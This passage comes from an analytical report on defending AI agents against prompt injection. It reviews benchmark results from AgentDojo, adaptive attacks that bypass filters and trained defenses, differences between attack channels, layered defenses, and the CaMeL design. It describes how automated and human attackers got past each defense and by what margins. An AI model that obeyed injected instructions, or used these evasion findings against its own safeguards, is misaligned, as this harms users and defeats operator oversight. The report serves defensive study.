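Voting did help a good deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same experiment that groups of three versions failed 19 times less often, on average, than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed more than 600 times less often. In another experiment, the improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on the test conditions. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that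 nobody can be sure extra versions are worth their cost without measuring how much the versions' failures depend on each other.

Recent repeats with AI-written programs have had similar results. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's task to AI coding agents from several companies and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

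Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved below 30%.

These are programming errors, so they are only indirect evidence about injection filters. They do suggest that a guard built on the same model as the agent it protects will share more of the agent's weaknesses than a guard built on a different model, though even the latter won't be fully independent. The experiments are probably too favorable to layered defenses in one respect, because their test inputs were chosen without regard to the programs' weaknesses, while an attacker looks for inputs on which every layer fails.

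It is easier to measure how often injection filters fail together than how often highly reliable programs do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Injection filters fail far more often than that. If three filters faced 3,000 attacks and never all missed the same one, a tester could be about 95% confident that their joint miss rate was below 0.1%. But this holds only if the 3,000 attacks are a random sample of the ones the system will face, and testers can't sample future attacks.

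### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini's practical advice is to choose each layer for its strength against whatever is most likely to get through the others. The best two detectors are then not always the best pair. Suppose half of all attacks hide text in a page's code and half use persuasive language in plain view:

| Filter | Misses of hidden text | Misses of persuasive text | Overall |
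|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| B | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| C | 30% | 4% | 17% |

If failures are independent within each type of attack, A and B together miss 1.1% of attacks, while A and C together miss 0.6%. C is therefore better to combine with A, even though it has the worst overall score. An operator could learn this only from results broken down by type of attack, which is why Littlewood and Strigini want testers to report them that way.

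The protection gained by duplicating a defense also depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that help direct traffic on the internet. If an intruder has to guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. If the servers all run software with the same flaw, the extra effort is minimal.

When any one filter can block a message, adding another can't let a larger share of attacks through, as long as attackers and operators behave as before, but it adds false alarms. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of legitimate messages, together they could block up to 3%, and users who lose that much real email may switch the filters off.

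### What the answer depends on

The value of a fix can vary severalfold with the mix of attackers. In the three-channel example, if 80% of attackers only ever send one email and the other 20% make one attempt through the best open channel, closing email cuts the average chance of success from 0.30 to 0.04. Use would have to grow by 650% to cancel that gain. If the proportions are reversed, the average falls only to 0.16, and growth of 88% would cancel the gain. Laboratory tests can't supply these proportions, because the testers choose the attackers. The proportions have to come from records of real attacks, which are incomplete.

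When one filter is added behind another, the overlap between their failures matters just as much. If each misses 10% of attacks, the second removes 90% of the remaining risk when their failures are independent, but none when they miss the same attacks. With the mix of familiar and new attacks described above, the second filter lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8.3%, a 17% reduction in risk that a 21% increase in use would cancel. Testers can measure overlap by recording which attacks each filter misses, and some experiments with combined defenses have begun doing this.

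Operators have more control over the change in exposure than over the other unknowns. Studies of whether protected computer users take more risks offer some evidence of how people usually react, but a company doesn't have to follow the average. If it keeps an agent's workload and permissions the same after installing a fix, g is zero, and even a 5% reduction in harm per use lowers total harm by 5%.

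## Benchmark tests of single defenses

Estimating how much a fix reduces risk requires attack success rates with and without it. Most published rates come from benchmarks, in which researchers give an agent simulated tasks, plant injections in the material it reads and count how many succeed. Much of this research uses the AgentDojo benchmark, so its design affects a large share of the evidence.

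### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and files; a bank; a travel booking service; and the workplace messaging program Slack. The agent uses tools as it would in a real product, and its actions change the simulated accounts.

In a security test case, the agent works on a user's task while an attacker uses an injection to try to make it do something else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives an example in which the user wants unread emails summarized and forwarded to a team leader, while the attacker wants calendar events sent to an outside server. The injection is placed where a stranger's text normally appears, such as in the body of an email. Afterward, ordinary software checks the accounts for changes such as a sent email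 or a money transfer, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

Each run tests whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal and whether it completes the user's task. Researchers report the first as the attack success rate and the second as utility, which they also measure with no attack present. They need both because a defense could get a perfect security score by hiding everything from the agent and making it useless.

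### What a 1% score means

An attack success rate of 1% on all 629 AgentDojo cases means about six attacks succeeded. The cases cover many tasks and attacker goals, but the benchmark's standard attack puts every goal into the same template. A 1% score is therefore good evidence that an agent resists that template in many situations, but not that it would resist other wordings.

A low attack success rate can come from the model itself rather than the defense. When Nasr and colleagues ran the standard attack on an undefended GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, it never succeeded. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a 0.3% success rate on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Any defense added to these models will have a success rate near zero against static attacks, even if it does nothing.

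An agent can also score well because it hesitates. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes AgentDojo runs in which no attack succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent had often put off financial actions when the details were unclear. The researchers then ran tests with instructions that made it act more independently. They also point out that AgentDojo counts an attack as a failure if the agent tries to do what the attacker wanted but sends the money to the wrong account, although the user would still lose the money.

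In another respect the benchmark is harder on agents than real life, because it places the injection where the agent will read it. Many real systems first search a large collection of documents and pass only the best matches to the model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that searches using natural questions never retrieved ordinary malicious text from any of 11 such collections, although they also showed that a capable attacker can get around this. A benchmark rate therefore measures how often an attack works once the agent has read it. A user's risk also depends on how often agents encounter injections.

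### Twelve defenses, each tested alone

Adaptive attacks do much better than the standard template. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used them to bypass all eight defenses they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues released a larger study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defenses of four types, each on its own:

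- Prompt-based defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has chosen to discourage harmful answers.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist by training it on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate model to classify text as safe or unsafe.
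- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel tests whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions anyway.

The team used AgentDojo for eight of them:

| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
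| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 15% to 28% | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 23% | 95% |

The filter results are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON results are for agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3. Adaptive attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked. The other four defenses also failed. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, and attacks on Data Sentinel could redirect the model to a different task about as well as they could with no defense. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which mainly target jailbreaks, let through at least 96% of attacks.

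In the AgentDojo tests, an automated search could try up to 800 texts on each of 80 cases, and an attack counted as successful if any text worked for that case. When attacking the filters, the search also had access to the filter's confidence score for whether each text was an attack. Someone who plants text on a web page would rarely have that information.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. For every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75% and the participants together in all of them. The team acknowledges that this last comparison favors the humans, because it compares hundreds of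 people with a single run of the search.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates aren't necessarily comparable across defenses. They mostly followed the tests in each defense's original paper and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. They gave their attackers large computing budgets to learn whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They left out defenses that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside content, because attacks on these defenses would have been bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios.

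The gap between a defense's static and adaptive scores shows how badly the static score can mislead. Comparing adaptive scores with and without the defense shows whether it helps. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in every case without a defense, in 99% of cases with Spotlighting, and in 95% with Prompt Sandwiching. The team concludes that these prompt-based defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model, which is nearly true for Gemini.

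On GPT-5 Mini, however, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The drop to 47% is too large to be due to sampling chance in 80 cases, though the search's results vary a lot between runs. At least on this model, Spotlighting, a very simple defense, may have stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

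### A weaker attacker and vaguer requests

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses against a more limited attacker, who doesn't know which defense is present or exactly what the user will ask for. This attacker learns only how many times each attack text worked and has six rounds to improve it. They argue that anyone who can post content an agent might read, and can pay for access to a good AI model, could carry out this attack.

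On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Protect AI let through 7.2% of static attacks and 15.4% of adaptive ones, and a filter called DataFilter let through 12.6% and 33.4%. When PIGuard was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, only 4.6% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to one the user provides. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The most open requests leave even the action to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address.

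PIGuard's adaptive rate on GPT-4o-mini was 17.3% for fully specified requests and 54.2% for the most open ones. If a user has told the agent to do whatever a web page says, an attacker no longer needs text that looks like an instruction to override anything. The injection can look like one more item on the list, and a filter that removed such items would make the list useless. Open requests were riskier without any defense as well: the standard static attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on them, compared with 63.9% or less on the others. (Defenses that restricted the agent's actions mostly avoided this pattern.)

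This suggests that a company could lose the benefit of a filter without using its agent more often. Suppose it sees PIGuard's 0% static score, decides the agent is safe and replaces its fully specified tasks with open-ended ones. If its agent behaved like the one in this test, the success rate of adaptive attacks would roughly triple, from 17.3% to 54.2%, even with the filter still running. The company could not predict this increase from an overall score or a static one.

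### Why defenses tuned to known patterns fail

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, looked for the reason behind these failures. On two small models, they tested seven defenses, most of which Nasr and colleagues had also broken. On one model, the average success rate across the defenses was 21.7% for the best static attack and 41.8% for the best adaptive one.

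He and colleagues identify two reasons these defenses fall short. First, the defenses judge whether incoming text looks or behaves like a known injection. The attacker can reword that text, but the user's request stays the same, so the researchers think a defense should check whether the agent's next action follows from the request. Second, defenses that train the model on attacks usually draw their examples from a few templates. Generating more examples doesn't necessarily help, because an automated attacker tends to keep repeating a trick once it finds one that works.

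The rise from 21.7% to 41.8% probably overstates the difference between static and adaptive attacks, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on cases picked for their vulnerability. To save money, they used just 40 of these cases, compared with 420 cases for the static attacks.

Their explanation may also be incomplete. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, built a filter that keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and drops the rest, so it doesn't depend on a list of known attack patterns that could go out of date. On a test with long documents, static attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time, but an attacker who knew exactly how the filter worked succeeded 23.20% of the time. This is still far better than many of the results above, so anchoring a defense to the user's request does seem to help. However, an attacker can write text that looks relevant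 to that request.

He and colleagues used their diagnosis to build a new defense. They trained a model on attacks generated by another model, which they rewarded for variety as well as success, and taught the defended model to check its actions against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average was below 4% on both models. These are good results, but the defense's designers ran the tests themselves. MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% attack success rate before outsiders reached 96%. Their test was static, which made it much easier to pass than an adaptive one, but the new defense still needs a test by outsiders who are trying to break it.

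### Protecting one channel and measuring another

Each test so far puts injections into one channel, usually the text that a tool returns. To learn whether a narrow mitigation leaves other channels open, researchers would have to protect one channel and attack through another. Few have done this, and the evidence is limited.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They used AgentDojo to compare two entry channels, a tool's output and its description, by placing the same injection in each and changing nothing else. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, also recommends isolating one variable at a time, based on a study of 14 models.

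Across 13 undefended models, the effect of moving the text was sometimes enormous:

| Model | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |

None of the 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool output succeeded, but the model was far more vulnerable through tool descriptions. The same was true of Gemini 3 Flash, the only other model with an attack success rate below 10% for tool output. Most models had no such gap. For the median model, the success rate for the worse of the two channels was only 1.4 percentage points higher than for tool output. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but a buyer relying on the usual test of tool output would have picked these two as the safest.

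Sakib and colleagues then added defenses on three models in the banking setting:

| Defense | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withholding some tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request prevented about 43% of the attacks through tool output that would otherwise have succeeded. It prevented none through tool descriptions, where the success rate rose slightly, perhaps by chance. The 43% reduction holds against an attacker who can only send emails to the agent's user, because that attacker can't edit a tool's description. An attacker who supplies the tool controls both channels and would use the description instead. Withholding tools stopped both kinds of attack, but the agent then completed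 less than half as many tasks as before.

The experiment covers two channels, one main family of attack texts and, for the defenses, three models in one setting. It shows that a defense may reduce the measured risk without reducing the actual risk from an attacker who can use both channels, but it doesn't show that real attackers would switch channels.

Other research suggests that some protections do carry over to other channels. *SecPO* (2026) describes a model trained only against injections in text. An adaptive attacker using text written on images never succeeded against it, even with up to 1,600 tries per target. The same attack succeeded 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the goal, against both the model without this training and a version trained with MetaSecAlign's method. *SecPO*'s training barely affected the model's ability to answer questions about ordinary images.

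A defense that nominally covers one channel can therefore protect another, but not always. MetaSecAlign's method also relies on text, and it carried over poorly. This may be because the newer training taught the model something general about whose instructions to follow, while the older training mostly taught it to recognize certain texts. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested direct edits to a model's internal activity. Some edits made attacks less likely to succeed, but an edit that worked for one channel generally worked poorly for others.

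Even on a single channel, a defense's results on one model may not apply to another. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested an added instruction not to use any tool unless the user's own message calls for it. In its tests, the instruction lowered the success rate of image attacks from 85% to 18% on one model and from 47% to 8% on another, but only from 47% to 46% on a third. The attacker had prepared the images without knowing about the defense, so an adaptive attacker might have done better on all three.

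### What AI companies report by type of product

AI companies now publish some test results by type of attack or product, usually in the system card for a new model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol with injections written by another of its models. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

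The gap between direct and indirect defense remained in the next generation. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests were comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter, from 3.77% to 2.87%. OpenAI describes its larger GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.99% figure accurately measures resistance to direct attacks, but it is of little use to a company whose agent reads strangers' email, where injections are indirect.

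Anthropic reports prompt injection results by the kind of work an agent does. The previous section's coding and graphical-interface results for Claude Opus 4.6 came from tests without added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative reduction of 27%. The safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 tries would still have succeeded more often than not.

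Newer models have done much better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic chose those scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will face. If they were, the true success rate of attacks would probably be below about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers reached their goal within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

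Opus 5 improved in several kinds of work at once, which is modest evidence that training a model's general behavior protects more than one channel. But these tests don't isolate the effect of a single fix. A new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, and the attacks may differ from one kind of product to another. The results also don't show what happens to an agent's other channels when a developer protects just one. The small experiment by Sakib and colleagues is more informative on that question than the much larger tests by AI companies.

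### Do worst-case tests undervalue filters?

A defender of filters could reply that few attackers have 800 tries, a large computing budget and access to the filter's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, writing that detectors can "provide practical value by blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks" and calling them a useful but limited part of a broader strategy.

The results for PIGuard give a rough idea of how much the attacker matters:

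| Attacker | Agent's model | No filter | With PIGuard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template (Nasr and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Six rounds of revision (Ma and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | 47% |
| Up to 800 tries (Nasr and colleagues) | GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 49% | 35% |
| Up to 800 tries (Nasr and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 71% | 29% |

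The models and scoring differ, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The filter reduced the success rate in every row, even against the strongest attacker, which supports the view that a single filter is a useful layer. But by the formula in the previous section, a 41% increase in use cancels a 29% reduction. An operator who saw only the top row would think that no increase in use could cancel the benefit.

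PIGuard also slowed the attacker down. When the search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 tries without the filter and 46 with it. On GPT-5 Mini, the typical number rose from 58 to 82. This is some evidence for the claim by Google and others that partial protections make attacks more expensive, though an automated attacker can easily make another 33 tries.

All these benefits came with a loss of usefulness. With PIGuard, the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Few companies would accept that drop. Most would probably adjust the filter to block less, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would then keep its modest advantage.

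The human contest may not show how well filters work against ordinary people, even though its participants ranged from experts to beginners. For most of the defenses, the organizers offered the same task with and without the defense and counted how many submissions succeeded. With MELON, the success rate fell on five of six model versions, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with PromptGuard it rose on five of six, and with Protect AI it rose on every version that anyone managed to attack.

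A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier. A likelier explanation is that different people attempted the two versions, or that successful participants kept resubmitting improved texts, which the scoring rewarded. Each comparison also used only one pair of tasks. The contest therefore can't establish how much a filter helps against ordinary attackers.

Even if most attackers are unskilled, they can copy attacks from skilled ones. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts, and only about 3% succeeded. But the attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on stronger ones. Once other attackers have a text that beats a well-protected agent, a test with old templates no longer represents the attacks a filter will face. How long a filter stays useful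 depends on how quickly such texts spread and how quickly its developer can respond, and none of these benchmarks measures either.

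## Experiments with combined defenses and limits on what agents may do

Most of the single defenses in the previous section failed against a determined adaptive attacker. A supporter of defense in depth could reply that nobody should rely on one defense. To test whether combining defenses helps, researchers have to let an attacker adapt to the whole combination and compare the result with how each defense performs alone.

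### An input defense with an output check

Bayoumi and colleagues ran such a test on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their layered defense acts before and after the model answers. First, software wraps the user's message in markers, tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, and adds a reminder of its safety rules. After answering, the same model checks its answer in a new conversation that contains only the answer and an instruction to look for harm. If the model finds any, the software sends a refusal instead.

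The attacker was another language model, with ten tries at each of 300 harmful requests. It saw only the answers that the defense released, so it had to get past both steps:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded on Qwen | Attacks that succeeded on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| Reminder only | 60.3% | 16.3% |
| Markers only (Spotlighting) | 56.7% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 45.0% | 11.7% |

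On Qwen, about a fifth fewer attacks succeeded against the layered defense than against Spotlighting, the better of the two single defenses. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. On Llama, the reminder alone did nearly as well as the layered defense, and the gap of 4.7 percentage points could be due to chance.

Most of the layered defense's advantage over a single input defense seems to come from the output check. In the static test on Qwen, 20.3% of attacks got past Spotlighting. Using the markers and the reminder together lowered this only to 18.3%, but adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues think the input measures share a weakness, because both need the model to keep obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. In the adaptive test on Qwen, 73% of the requests that beat Spotlighting also beat the reminder, compared with the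 60% that independent failures would have produced. (Some requests may simply be easier to attack under any defense.)

The output check is harder for an attacker to manipulate because the conversation it reads doesn't include the attacker's message. However, the breakdown by layer comes from the static test, so the check could contribute a smaller share of the protection against an adaptive attacker. The check also depends on the model's ability to recognize harm in its own answers, which may be why the layered defense lost 35 points to the adaptive attacker on Qwen and only 8 on Llama.

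These attacks were jailbreaks, which aim to elicit harmful text, whereas an injection often aims to cause an action that looks harmless. For example, if an injection makes an assistant omit a deadline from its summary of an inbox, the assistant cannot notice the omission by rereading the summary.

### A filter for known secrets

A much narrower control did better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro standing instructions that contained three secrets: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the most successful and rewrote them for the next round. Over more than 20,000 attacks, the researchers compared no defense, six single defenses and two combinations.

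Five of the six single defenses eventually leaked most or all of what they protected. Screening incoming messages failed first, in round 39, even though it used both fixed patterns and a second model. Placing security rules at the start and end of the instructions worked longest, until round 277. In a separate 25-round test, that defense leaked nothing worse than a phrase, so a short test would have made it look nearly perfect.

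The sixth defense was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

This filter worked because the developer knew exactly what it had to block. The code compares each answer with a fixed text, and nothing the attacker writes can change how the comparison works. The input screen, by contrast, had to cover every way of asking for the secrets.

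The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, though, because the test for a leak was nearly the same as the filter's own test. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if an answer contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions, and the filter would block almost any such answer. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would escape both the filter and the score. The experiment therefore shows that attackers couldn't get the filter to stop applying its rule, but it doesn't show that they learned nothing. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The paper also recommends keeping secrets out of the instructions, which would make the filter unnecessary for protecting them.

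Guarding a known secret is much easier than deciding whether an agent's action is legitimate. A login token shouldn't appear in an answer no matter who asks, and a rule that blocks it is dependable partly because it covers so little. But sending a file or marking an email as read can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted, which a list of forbidden text can't determine.

Deep and colleagues also combined all the defenses except the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10, and a single complete secret counts for 0.30. So no secret appeared word for word, although each of these defenses had failed within 2,770 attacks when used alone. This is one run, but it is evidence that several weak defenses can be much stronger together.

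### Stacks of similar detectors

Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat 12 single defenses, were less hopeful about combining detectors (filters that use a model). They write that stacking more of them "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem" and that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. Their main experiments tested each defense in isolation, so they provide less evidence about combinations than about single filters.

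But their explanation is convincing. Three of the four detectors they tested are small classifiers of the same type, trained on known attacks mixed with ordinary text. Many of the texts that got through didn't look harmful or contain an open attempt to override the user, and one resembled a routine note about office policy. A detector strict enough to catch such a note would also block many real ones. A second detector with similar training would have the same tradeoff, so the two would tend to miss the same attacks.

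The results of Deep and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this. They combined several kinds of defense, and their attacker saw only the chatbot's answers, while Nasr and colleagues' automated search also received each filter's confidence score. The attacks also had different goals. Getting a chatbot to repeat a secret verbatim requires one specific output, whereas many different texts might persuade an agent to take an action.

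Munirathinam tested a more varied stack on a very small scale. He wrote 20 attacks that exploited a known blind spot in one detector, cutting its detection rate from 100% to zero. His tool's full set of 34 detectors still caught all 20, and the set caught 14 after he switched off a classifier that judges meaning. Variety clearly helps against an attacker who has studied only one layer, but these attacks weren't designed to evade the other 33 detectors. On 30 other injections, worded to blend into business documents, the stack without that classifier caught 22 and wrongly flagged two of 20 clean documents.

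### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which develops Willison's 2023 idea of giving one model access to tools and having another read untrusted text. CaMeL doesn't try to recognize attacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and adapts it to new tasks. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers.

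Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill that is somewhere in the inbox. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the inbox. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the amount, it passes the email to a second model, which is "quarantined", meaning that it can't use any tools.
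3. The software stores the second model's answer under a name such as "amount", with a label recording that it came from an email. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against rules about where data may go. For example, a rule might let an email supply the amount of a payment but not the account that receives it.

The separation in the first two steps guarantees what Foerster and colleagues call control flow integrity. Before the system opens any email, the program fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. An injection that asks the agent to forward the inbox will fail however the attacker words it and however many times they try, because the program has no step for forwarding anything.

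The guarantee doesn't cover the data that the program handles. For instance, a false email could still inflate the bill, because the rule in this example accepts the amount stated in an email. The rules in the fourth step can close such gaps, but only if someone writes them correctly.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Rules about tools and data offer little protection when the attacker only wants to mislead the reader. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) cites false information and phishing links in an email summary as examples. In the missed-deadline scenario, CaMeL would have stopped the assistant from marking the message as read, but the quarantined model could still have left the deadline out of its summary.

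*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) credits CaMeL with protecting both the user's instructions and the flow of data, but notes that it also assumes each tool behaves as described. Sakib and colleagues found that tool descriptions can be a weak point. A planning model has to know what its tools do, so a malicious description could reach the one model that CaMeL is supposed to keep away from untrusted text.

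Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must write instructions in advance for whatever might appear, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. Foerster and colleagues found that a misleading advertisement could make the quarantined model report the wrong thing, causing the program to follow one of these prepared instructions and, for example, click on the ad. Checking the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation didn't reliably prevent this. The researchers tested the design without CaMeL's data rules, which are difficult to apply to a tool as general as a mouse click.

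The design can't handle requests whose steps are on a web page, such as an online to-do list, because the planning model would have to read the page to write the steps down. Filters were also least effective on these requests. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to support them is for the user to mark the content as trusted. This leaves the decision to the user but doesn't make the content safer.

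### When outside text passes for trusted data

An injection usually works because the agent mistakes the attacker's text for an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks in which the agent mistakes that text for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent keeps doing what the user asked but relies on false information.

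One experiment tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in a modified version of AgentDojo. With no added defense, 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded, a low rate that the researchers attribute to the model's training, but 49.1% of 108 data attacks did.

This result matters to companies that combine a trained model with other layers. Gavish lists four kinds of protection in Google Workspace: fixed rules in software, classifiers, added instructions and the training of Gemini. The fixed rules include limits on which tools an agent may use one after another. He writes that the training lowered attack success rates without making the model less efficient at ordinary work, but he gives no figures for how much each layer adds.

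In tests by Choi and colleagues, a classifier added to the trained model flagged none of the 108 data attacks, and 50.0% succeeded. With a second model reviewing the agent's actions, 45.4% still succeeded. The second model referred 14 attacks to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so the person would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

Limits on the agent and changes to the data's format worked better:

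| Added defense | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Limits on each tool call (a system called Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

The test also measured the parts of CaMeL separately. With the two models but no data rules, 25.0% of attacks succeeded. Adding the rules in their normal form lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because a bug caused some data to lose its label. The strict version, which tracks data more thoroughly, including how one value can indirectly influence another, stopped every attack. A sound design can therefore still let attacks through if the software has bugs.

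The attacks came from a fixed list, so adaptive attackers might well do better against the unpredictable codes and Progent. The zero for strict CaMeL is more likely to hold against such attackers, because its rules depend on where data came from and not on how an attacker worded it. But the rules must be complete, and Choi and colleagues expect complete rules to be much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark.

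### The cost in useful work

Strict CaMeL failed 58% of the tasks that the unprotected agent could complete. In a separate test, *AgentSys* (2026) also found that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL and that it completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens in that test, more than twice as many as Progent. *AgentSys* proposes a competing design, so its comparison warrants some caution.

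*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), by contrast, describes the reduction in tasks completed with CaMeL as "comparatively modest". Part of the disagreement may come from testing different versions and models. The paper also predicts that the reduction will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

The work on screen-operating agents supports that expectation. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed as an ordinary agent, the version with separate planning completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the planning model and hardly at all on which model processed the screen images. They used models from 2025, so the drop in completed tasks may be smaller with newer planners. But better planning won't help with requests whose steps are in the outside content.

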